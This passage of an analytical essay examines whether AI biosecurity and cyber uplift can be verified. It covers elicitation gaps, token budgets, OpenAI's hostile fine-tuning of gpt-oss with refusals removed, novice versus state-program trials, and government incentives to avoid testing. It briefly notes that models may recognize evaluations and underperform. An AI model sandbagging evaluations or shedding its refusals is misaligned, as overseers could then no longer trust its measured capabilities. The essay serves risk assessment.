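A treaty would also have to specify what happens after such an admission. A trial the size of Active Site's would have only about a 30% chance of clearing a completely harmless model against a margin of 2. If an inconclusive result counted as a violation, most harmless models tested in trials of that size would be banned. If it counted as compliance, governments would again have a reason to keep their trials small.

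## Could better use of the same model have changed the result?

Even a trial with thousands of participants measures only what they get out of the model, and many may use it badly. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the participants given model access in Active Site's trial never uploaded an image, although novices growing cells have to judge by eye whether they are healthy. A more skilled user might have gained more from the same models.

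The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get out of a model and what it could do. It varies widely. A larger computing budget let the best models complete cyber tasks about seven times as long, but it made almost no difference on a set of medical questions.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

A test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, as Barnett and Thiergart argue. For example, a model might answer 35% of a set of questions correctly with internet access, but 60% after further training. Testers who never do that training can truthfully report 35% without knowing how much higher the model could score.

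This reasoning holds only if the successes were real. METR (2025) notes that an early version of ProtocolQA, a set of questions about errors in laboratory procedures, overestimated what models could do. A score inflated by leaked answers or faulty grading can't be treated as a lower bound on a model's ability.

Tests can also be too easy to reveal a model's full ability. The longest task in one set of cyber tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) would take a person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeed almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, so the set can't measure how much more they can do.

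A model may recognize a test and underperform on it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated. That does not prove the model underperformed.

### What testers may leave untried

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques for improving a finished model. They measured each improvement by the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen data, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

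These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and each gain applied only to certain benchmarks. Some of the gap has also closed since 2023, because developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools. But the survey showed that a model can become more capable after testing ends, without anyone training a new one. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous.

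The easiest technique is better prompting, which can lead a model to check its work or change its approach. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tried a simple version in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, inviting models to improve an answer or try something different without saying whether the answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this raised the share of questions that models answered correctly at least once by 9.3 percentage points. A real user would gain less, because nobody would tell them which answer was correct.

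Refusals can hide nearly everything a model knows. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on long questions about biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it beat the expert score of about 20%.

Tools and scaffolding (software that gives a model memory or a way to work in many steps) let a model look things up and recover from mistakes. They produced the jump that Barnett and Thiergart described, from 5% to 71% on software flaws. But a tool that helps in one field may not help in another. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to web search and the removal of refusals. In cyber exercises, the model did not try to search 74% of the time, and searching turned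 up something useful only 4% of the time.

Fine-tuning on relevant examples can teach a model how to approach a kind of task. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that Qwen3-14B, a small open model, solved 2.0% of the tasks in one hacking benchmark on the first attempt before fine-tuning and 7.7% after. A second attempt raised the score of the model without fine-tuning to only 3.0%.

There is less evidence on using several models together. In principle, one model can catch another's errors or supply knowledge it lacks. Zhang and colleagues gave their novices a choice of models, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different ones. But no group was limited to a single model, so the study cannot show how the choice affected their results. OpenAI also tried training gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful hacking attempts, but this did not improve its performance.

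### How much difference does computing time make?

A model uses tokens to plan, operate tools and correct mistakes during a long task, and testers usually cap how many it can use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends treating ability as a curve that shows how the score changes with this token budget. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the model could have scored higher with more tokens.

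In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published tests with unusually large token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. A tester who stopped at 2 million would see only the 5% rate and could conclude that the model was nearly harmless.

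A cap on tokens affects the longest tasks most. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, one of its simulated attacks. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have returned a null result even for a model that could complete it with more. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the most capable models complete longer tasks 80% of the time, up from about 2 hours of human work to 14. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on simulated attacks against a corporate network and an industrial control system, and found no plateau in performance as the budget grew.

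Cost is a weak reason to set a low token cap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in the cyber suite McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,600, compared with $1.9 million for Active Site's laboratory trial.

To check whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

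*remaining growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2*

Score growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and growth below one point counts as weak. A model that scored 60% with 25 million tokens and 62% with 50 million would still be improving at 6.6 points per tenfold increase. All ten models that took the cyber suite were still improving at more than one point per tenfold increase at 50 million tokens, so even their scores at 50 million are lower bounds.

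Gains outside cyber were much less consistent. The table shows the average improvement when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from the usual level, or from the top of the usual range.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
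| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the two software benchmarks already had generous budgets. Surprisingly, even a budget hundreds of times larger barely helped on HealthBench.

Feedback may explain part of the difference. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer to Humanity's Last Exam was correct, further attempts added 25.2 points, compared with 9.3 points when they didn't. AISI likewise suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A model can learn within seconds whether an attack on a test computer worked, while the result of a biology procedure may take days.

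None of these benchmarks covers biological weapons. HealthBench is probably the closest. Wallace and colleagues found no improvement when several copies of gpt-oss voted on answers to biology questions. So a small computing budget is a serious objection to a null result in cyber but a weaker one in biology, at least until someone runs the same experiment on biological tasks.

A token budget that was large enough to test last year's models may be too small for this year's, because AISI found that newer models make better use of extra tokens. When it measured recent progress in cyber with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the trend was about 60% steeper. A government that kept its token budget fixed would miss part of that progress.

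### Did people in the trials underuse the models?

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often scored lower than models working alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the models scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. The models were given only a plain question, so the novices could have improved their scores by copying more of the models' answers.

People did add something on Humanity's Last Exam, where novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from this set online, and the team stopped collecting data on it early. On a test about human pathogens, the novices scored almost the same as the average model.

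The evidence from Active Site is more ambiguous. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so most were not ignoring the models. If underuse was the main problem, heavier users should have done better. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are consistent with either a large benefit or none. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. Uploading more images did not predict success either, so the 40% who uploaded none may not have hurt their chances much.

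Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models well may take more skill than participants could learn from a four-hour course and eight weeks of practice. Chatting more with the models doesn't necessarily help, especially if a novice can't tell when an answer is wrong. A trial could measure how much this skill matters by giving one group an experienced operator to prompt the models for them.

### OpenAI's test of a hostile user

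The study of gpt-oss by Wallace and colleagues is the clearest published attempt to find out what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further, and the company cannot recall it or repair its safeguards afterwards. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as they could.

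They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology problems and web browsing, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

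The researchers compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a stronger model that the company kept on its servers, and with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how but scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

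After the cyber training, scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and the model completed none of five longer simulated attacks without hints. Other methods, including choosing the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues think the model had already received so much general training in using tools that hacking exercises added little. It typically failed by mismanaging its time or giving up too early. *Cyber-Zero* found a larger relative gain from fine-tuning, but started with a much weaker model.

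OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below its "High" capability threshold and might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models without significantly advancing them. These findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

The comparison with rival models is stronger evidence than it looks. The researchers did not fine-tune those models, which made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was and so worked against OpenAI's interest. The claim that gpt-oss was below "High" is less secure because it relies on the earlier judgment about o3. According to METR, o3 had already passed the expert level on three of four biology tests, so that judgment depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. The researchers also tested no human users, so they had to infer from the model's own scores how much it would help novices.

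METR reviewed the method before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 suggestions, which had to be feasible within 14 business days, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent requests fulfilled. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, but it did not share them. Without those thresholds, an outsider can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 but not how close either model was to "High".

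OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that outside reviewers made 22 recommendations in total and that the company acted on 11. OpenAI declined a recommendation, marked as urgent by a reviewer, to let the model make several attempts on every test and select the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain. It also acknowledged that its cyber scores were probably lower bounds.

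Other reactions were mostly favorable, and Mowshowitz collected several in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, praised the company for doing the fine-tuning and for disclosing which advice it had rejected. He also pointed out that OpenAI had once promised equally rigorous tests for all its leading models and then dropped the promise. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was mostly satisfied with the biological tests but still saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been "High".

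Mowshowitz doubted that the advance over other open models was small. He also worried that developers could keep releasing models indefinitely, each slightly better than what was already available. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning, and say that developers should consider a model's absolute danger as well as the danger it adds.

### Real users are limited too

Testers can always think of another technique, so requiring them to try everything would make every negative finding worthless. That standard would also be wrong for many claims. A report about novices, for example, doesn't have to assume that they will spend a million dollars retraining a model, because most won't. McFadyen and colleagues consider results from both small and large budgets useful, because small budgets show what poorly resourced people could do and large ones show what well-resourced groups could do.

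Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a recent test in which two pandemic experts questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards. They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for dangerous ideas, and reported that the model was weak at coming up with new biological threats. That is reasonable evidence about people who would prompt it in the same way, though two testers are very few. We can learn little from it about what the experts themselves could have obtained by using everything they knew.

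Limits on what real users can do justify lighter testing if the claim names those users, the testers had at least the same skill and resources, and better methods will stay out of the users' reach for as long as they have the model. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose one user in 10,000 would discover a much better way of using a model. Twenty testers of ordinary skill would have about a 0.2% chance of finding it, but among 100,000 users somebody almost certainly would. Testers can partly make up for their small numbers with advantages such as access to a version of the model without refusals. However, once a user shares a discovery, people who lack the skill to make it themselves can still use it. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed, so a novice only has to download one.

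The number of attempts that money and patience allow also depends on the task. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional hacking exercises. Someone searching published software for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection. As the price of computing falls, an amateur may be able to afford a budget that only a company can afford today, before the model goes out of use.

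Few of these limits apply to a government. It could easily afford a million dollars of computing, and it could also hire specialists and train a model on data that no outside tester has seen. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the one in the study.

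## Can trials with novices measure help to a state weapons program?

Trials with novices are very weak evidence of how much a model would help a state weapons program, because nearly everything that determines uplift differs between the two. The table compares Active Site's trial with an extreme example, the Soviet biological weapons program. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) describes that program using sources that include interviews with more than 100 of its scientists.

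| | Active Site's trial | Soviet program |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 novices | About 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians |
| Time | Eight weeks | Began in 1928, relaunched in 1971, still expanding in 1987 |
| Money | $1.9 million | A billion-dollar five-year plan in 1987 |
| Facilities | One laboratory | 40 to 50 research, testing and production sites |
| Knowledge available without a model | The public internet | Its own secret results and foreign intelligence |
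| Goal | Three laboratory tasks | Weapons that an army could use |

A state weapons program today could be far smaller than past ones and still have trained staff and years to work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs, and adds that frontier models could accelerate them.

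These differences can raise or lower uplift. Trained staff know what to ask a model and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. An experienced biologist would probably have caught most of the planning mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found among Active Site's novices, but might not have needed a model to make a plan. Secret data can reduce uplift because the program already knows some of what the model could tell it. It can also increase uplift if the staff train a model on that data.

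Most of the research teams weren't trying to answer this question. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* defines real uplift as raising a naive person's skills to competence. By that definition, a model that saved a team of experts a year of work would provide no real uplift.

### How novices and experts can get opposite results

An expert team might need ten rounds of experiments to complete a research project. If each round takes one month to analyze the last results and design the next experiment, and two months to carry it out, the project takes 30 months. A model that halves the time for analysis and design would shorten each round to two and a half months and the project to 25.

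A trial could test the same model on novices who have eight weeks to complete the first experiment. Without the model, 5% succeed, and the rest fail because they can't do the manual work. The model is good at interpreting results, but the novices who fail never get any, so the success rate stays at 5% with the model. Even a perfect trial with a million novices would find no uplift, although the model saves the expert team five months.

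A trial with novices can also show a large benefit from a model that is useless to a state program. Another model might teach basic technique very well but be no better at designing experiments than the team's own scientists. It would triple the novices' success rate, from 5% to 15%, but the expert team would still need 30 months.

The expert team's saving follows a simple formula:

*new duration = old duration × [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]*

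Here *f* is the share of the schedule that the model can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. In the example, *f* is one-third and *s* is 2. The experiments take 20 months, so the project could not be shorter than that however fast the analysis became. But a model might also suggest better experiments. If the team then needed six rounds instead of ten, it would finish in 15 months.

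The saving can also disappear. If the team shares a test site that is free only once every three months, finishing the analysis two weeks early just means waiting two weeks longer for the site.

A model's abilities tend to improve together, so a null result with novices is probably some evidence about experts. Nobody has measured both groups on the same laboratory work, so the strength of that evidence is unknown. A ban that covered state programs would also need a different kind of threshold. Novices mostly fail, so researchers can measure uplift by counting successes. A well-funded program may well succeed eventually with or without a model, so uplift would mostly mean months saved, a smaller staff or better weapons.

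### Why nobody can run the right trial

A direct test would give a model to some state weapons programs and withhold it from others. Even if governments allowed this, there would be too few programs for strong evidence. Suppose six took part, three with the model, and those three finished first. Chance alone would produce that order one time in 20, so even the clearest possible result would only just reach the usual 5% standard.

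Researchers would also need to know how far each program would get without the model, and governments keep that secret. According to a book review for the Arms Control Association, outsiders knew very little about the Soviet program between 1972 and 1989, when one of its scientists defected to Britain. Anyone estimating uplift for that program in 1985 would have had almost no baseline. A government that reports compliance with a ban would presumably deny having a weapons program, so it could hardly offer one as a comparison group.

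### What held real programs back

Past programs give some idea of where weapons development loses time. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) examines the US and Soviet biological weapons programs and three smaller ones, run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She finds that development was slow and expensive, and that results rarely matched the investment. Access to materials and written instructions did not guarantee progress, because programs also had to build teams that worked well together, pass on unwritten skills and coordinate separate groups.

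*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews the book and summarizes its cases. The United States spent almost three decades building a complete research, production and testing capability without producing a biological weapon that fit its military's needs. Soviet central planning encouraged staff to concentrate on "correct" procedures and even to fake results. Iraq started with a reasonably strong group of scientists, but the regime replaced them with party loyalists. Both superpowers had long delays when they moved work between sites, because unwritten skills were hard to transfer.

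Secrecy made these problems worse. In an earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert programs suffer most because hiding the work restricts how knowledge spreads. Smithson gives an example from the Soviet program, where new scientists were told not to talk to colleagues in neighboring laboratories. Few people knew the full scope of the work, even in their own institute.

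No uplift trial measures any of this. If these were the main obstacles, even a model that answered every biology question perfectly might barely speed up a program, because it would not make a frightened manager admit that an experiment had failed. But a model might ease some organizational problems. If it reduced the need for specialists, the program would have fewer people to recruit, supervise and keep quiet. A scientist who may not talk to the laboratory next door could discuss a problem with a model running on the program's own computers. Earlier programs had no such models, so their history can't show how much one would help.

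The historical argument also depends on what counts as failure. Jacques Hymans, a reviewer in the roundtable, admires the book but objects that it never defines success. The Soviet program struggled for years to make weapons that suited the battlefield. Yet in 1979 anthrax leaked from one of its facilities in Sverdlovsk, and by Hymans's account the leak might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing toward the city. He also asks how such a badly managed program accomplished anything, and suggests that its size and fragmentation may have protected scientists from interference by Moscow.

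Iraq presents a similar problem. According to Hymans, the book treats the Iraqi program as an utter failure, but Smithson notes that UN inspectors forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological agents and turned them into weapons. Anyone measuring AI uplift for such a program would have to choose whether to judge progress by what its generals wanted or by its ability to kill a great many people, because a model could help with the second and not the first.

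### What Anthropic saw scientists do

AI developers can sometimes see how scientists linked to states use their models. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development:

- Virologists sought funding for research at a military institute that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Claude's filters blocked the requests for help with the application, but Claude later helped edit the resulting research.
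- Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters restricted this work to weaker models, and Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical.
- A customer of a service that resold access to Claude used it to draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research at a state-associated laboratory. This took about an hour.
- A researcher in a state-supported program built a catalog of venom molecules and a system for optimizing them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other drugs.
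- A researcher redesigning toxins for a national program told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withholds the names of their institutions and countries. The same research could lead to vaccines or medicines. In 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It presents the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models for work with possible military uses, not as evidence of an imminent threat.

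Anthropic points out that most researchers at Biopreparat, the civilian front for much of the Soviet bioweapons program, thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Scientists like these could describe their work to a model honestly and still be contributing to a weapon.

The cases also don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the scientists would have done without Claude. Drafting a grant application in an hour probably saved a lot of time, but the research may not have been slowed by writing applications. In the chikungunya case, the service the virologists used could switch to a competitor's model when Claude refused. The baseline for those users should therefore include the other model, and Claude might have added little even if AI as a whole helped them considerably.

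Anthropic's low estimate of uplift in the bird flu case is plausible, given how weak the models were, but the estimate is the company's own and reflects well on its safeguards. Anthropic also sees only what happens on its own service. A government could run a downloaded model on its own computers and leave no trace with any developer. The lack of an openly declared weapons project in Anthropic's records is therefore weak evidence that no such project uses AI.

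The same report covers conventional weapons, where the purpose was clearer. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers while developing a guided rocket, giving separate jobs to several copies of the model. A test firing apparently failed, and the group went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, so a study that counted only finished weapons would record no uplift, even though Claude had been doing the work of several engineers.

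### What could replace the missing trial?

Trials with experts would address the question more directly than trials with novices. Some desk-based trials with experts exist, and Anthropic's trial found that biologists with doctorates gained from using a model. Reviewers who looked in mid-2026 for a wet-lab trial with experts found none, and none appears to have come out since. In September, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggested that uplift may depend on users' existing expertise, but the large laboratory trial it describes, by Active Site, tested novices.

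Experts are difficult to compare because each knows different things. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes ten researchers, from doctoral researchers to a clinical pathologist, who used Claude to analyze their own data. Their tasks and starting points varied, and all ten already used language models at work. If a trial took the models away from half of such a group, it might overstate how much worse those people would do without them in the long run, because they would not yet have adjusted to the loss.

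A crossover trial would help, in which each expert does one task with the model and a similar one without it. Experts already know the basic techniques, so what they learned from the model in one task would distort the results of the next less than it would with novices.

If nearly everyone can finish, researchers can measure time instead of counting rare successes. The number of experts needed is approximately:

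*n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × σ² ÷ [ln(1 − r)]²*

Here *r* is the proportion of time saved, and *σ* measures how much the ratio between one person's two times varies for reasons other than the model. If *σ* is 0.4, the ratio typically varies by a factor of about 1.5, and a trial needs 28 experts to detect a 20% saving with 90% power. The same number would usually suffice to rule out a 20% saving if the model saved nothing. By contrast, a trial of Active Site's task would need about 1,000 novices to rule out a doubling of success.

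Those 28 experts would be doing harmless proxy tasks, so somebody would still have to estimate how much the result matters to a weapons program. If the tasks resemble the work that takes up a third of a 30-month project, a 20% time saving on that work would shorten the project by two months. Proxy tasks could include making a harmless product reliably in larger quantities, which would test one likely bottleneck that short novice trials leave out. They would be less useful for measuring the effects of secrecy or bad management. Civilian drug companies' records of project lengths before and after they adopted AI might give some evidence of its effect in large organizations, although many other things would also have changed.

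Cleared weapons scientists could compare the model's answers with secret knowledge that outside testers lack. They might recognize that an apparently harmless suggestion solves a problem that once took a program two years to solve, or that an alarming one would never work. States with nuclear arsenals still employ such scientists. Their biological weapons counterparts are much harder to find in the United States, which ended its offensive program in 1969. Someone who joined that year at age 25 would now be about 82. Current biodefense scientists know the biology but may never have worked in a weapons program.

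Expert judgment can also be wrong. The virologists whom Parry and colleagues surveyed before Active Site's trial overestimated the novices' success by more than any other group. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two or three years. That figure combines present and future risk and doesn't measure the size of the increase. Reviews by cleared scientists could ask more precise questions, such as how many months a particular answer would save. Reviewers should also judge a mix of answers from the model and from known experts, without being told which are which, to check whether they can recognize useful help.

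Analysts could also study the bottlenecks directly. They would list the steps a program has to complete, estimate how long each takes, and ask which ones a model could shorten. The formula above then gives the maximum time saved. If a model could help with only a tenth of the schedule, it could not shorten the project by more than a tenth, however capable it was. This approach is useful for a negative finding because testers don't have to find the best way to use the model.

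The ceiling is only as reliable as the list of steps, and outsiders have been badly wrong about these programs. Philip Egert, another reviewer in the roundtable, summarizes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that US assessments have a dismal record because they focused on materials and equipment and neglected knowledge and organization. The ceiling also assumes that the program keeps working the same way. A model that lets five people do the work of 50 could remove much of the coordination that the analyst treated as fixed.

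Together, these methods could support a rough upper estimate, such as "probably less than six months saved on a five-year project". Each step would need separate evidence, and the scientists best able to check the estimate could not publish their reasons.

### Would a ban limited to terrorism avoid the problem?

Negotiators could write a ban that covered only help to terrorists and other private groups. The novices in trials would then be more like the users the ban covered, and nobody would have to measure uplift for a secret government program. A practical reason to treat states separately is that they may call for different defenses. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes an analysis arguing that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter a state program. The Biological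 Weapons Convention also already forbids states to develop biological weapons, with or without AI.

Trials with novices wouldn't be enough even for this narrower ban. Aum Shinrikyo's members included trained scientists, and a group like that might gain from a model in ways that undergraduates wouldn't. Trials would have to include small teams and people with advanced training, and give them months to work, since a committed group wouldn't have to stop after eight weeks.

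The narrower ban would also leave out inexperienced states. In the survey that Bettelheim and Owens report, experts said AI's chief threat was lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. A government starting its first weapons program might be more like a well-funded group of beginners than like the Soviet Union, so novice trials could be somewhat informative about it. But that government could also hire experienced foreigners, buy equipment openly for civilian use and keep trying for a decade.

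A ban on help to terrorists could still be worthwhile, and a finding of no uplift would be easier to defend under it. But the ban would not address an official's fear that a rival government will use its own models to build weapons. That government could truthfully report that its model gave terrorists no meaningful help, even if its own weapons scientists used it every day.

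## Why might a government avoid testing its own models thoroughly?

A finding of uplift can harm a government more than the knowledge helps it. Under a treaty ban, the finding could amount to admitting a violation. It could also delay a model that the country's leading AI company was about to sell, and embarrass ministers who had called the model safe. Rivals would learn that the model was worth stealing. A light test is cheap and usually finds no uplift, so it probably avoids these problems.

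A government can test its models too little without anyone lying. A budget office can approve a small test because money is short, the testers can do their best with it, and a minister can accurately report that they found no uplift. To outsiders, this looks the same as strategic ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something because knowing it would bring burdens or duties.

### Not testing, testing weakly and hiding results

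A government that does not test its models can truthfully say it has no evidence of uplift, but it has no report to show. If it tests weakly, it has a report in which every sentence may be true, but the test would probably have found no uplift even if the model gave some. If it tests well, it can learn whether its models give uplift and publish only the findings that they don't.

The harm from publishing only null results depends on what the government leaves out. Suppose it tests ten models thoroughly, once each, finds uplift in four and publishes reports on the other six. Those six reports are as reliable as they would be if it had published everything. Readers are misled only if they assume the four unreported models are safe. But if the government tests one model several times and publishes only the run that found nothing, the published null is weaker evidence, as in the earlier example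 of a tester who runs three versions of a test.

A government can also combine these methods. If it tests a model thoroughly in secret and finds uplift, it knows which tasks to leave out of the public test.

### When silence gives bad news away

In theory, hiding results should not work. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), the economist Sanford Grossman imagined a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he writes "at least six" on a box, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have written "at least seven". If he writes nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. So he does best by giving the true number.

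Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman or regulated firm that chooses which facts to show a buyer or regulator. The buyer or regulator responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything missing is very unfavorable, so the salesman or firm discloses everything. If this held for weapons tests, an official could treat every missing report as a finding of uplift, and governments that found no uplift would hurry to publish their results.

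Weapons tests rarely meet the conditions for Grossman's or Milgrom's argument. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and they can check the label later. Milgrom's regulator can tell when the firm is withholding something, and reporting has no drawbacks in itself. An outsider usually can't see whether a government has tested a model, and can't check the result without access to the model. Even a government with good news may keep quiet, because a full report would describe dangerous work.

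Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the managers have such information. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes why skeptics then can't assume that silence means bad news. Some sellers are silent because they know nothing, so sellers with bad news can stay silent too and pass for uninformed.

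Suppose an official thinks there is a 40% chance that a model gives uplift, and that any test would be perfectly accurate. The government would publish a finding of no uplift but keep quiet about a finding of uplift. Silence then raises the official's estimate to 100% if the official is certain that the government has tested, to 57% if there is a 50% chance that it has, and to 43% if there is a 10% chance. A government that wants to hide bad news therefore benefits from a reputation for not testing much.

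### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

Requiring governments to publish whatever they find makes testing less attractive to them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. A company can keep quiet about a bad result if disclosure is voluntary, but loses sales if it has to disclose it. Compulsory disclosure therefore makes the information worth less to companies, and fewer of them seek it.

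A duty to publish also makes silence less suspicious. If everyone obeys the duty, a government that has published nothing has not tested, so the official's estimate returns to 40%, from 57% when silence might have meant concealment. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied the case in which testing is free, where this effect is clearest. Without a duty to publish, buyers assume that any sensible seller has taken a free test, so silence looks bad and the seller is under pressure to test and publish. A duty to publish removes that pressure, because the seller can decline to test and stay silent without seeming to hide a bad result.

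A duty to publish may still be justified. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) finds that voluntary disclosure leads people to seek too much information from society's point of view, and that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose what they learn. Some information only helps one side get a better price, but a government can use information about weapons uplift to repair a model or keep it off the market.

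Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure produces more testing, but the additional results that reach the public are all favorable. That might be acceptable if the aim were for governments to understand their own models. It is much less useful to an official in a rival government, who most needs the unfavorable results.

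### A government that prefers not to know

A small game shows how the incentives work. Suppose that knowing whether its model gives uplift is worth 10 to a government, in arbitrary units, because it could then fix the model or guard it better. There is a 0.4 probability that a test would find uplift, and a finding would cost the government 40 in delay, embarrassment and trouble under the treaty. The test is perfectly accurate, costs almost nothing to run, and its result becomes public. The value of testing is:

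*10 − 0.4 × 40 = −6*

Testing is worth −6 to the government and not testing is worth 0, so the government doesn't test. If other states impose a penalty of 8 for not testing, not testing is worth −8, and the government tests. Any penalty above 6 would be enough.

The probability of finding uplift matters as much as the damage the finding would do. Without a penalty, this government would test only if it thought the chance of finding uplift was below 25%. Governments that expect a clean result would volunteer, while those with the most dangerous models would not. A long list of voluntary null results could therefore be honest and still provide little evidence about the models that nobody tested.

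The penalty of 8 is enough to make the government run a test, but not necessarily a good one. Suppose it can run a light test that detects real uplift only a quarter of the time and provides a quarter of the benefit of knowing. The chance of a damaging finding falls to 0.1, so the light test is worth 2.5 − 4, or −1.5. If the light test satisfies the rule, the government will prefer it to the full test, and an even weaker test would suit the government better still.

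### Do people really choose not to know?

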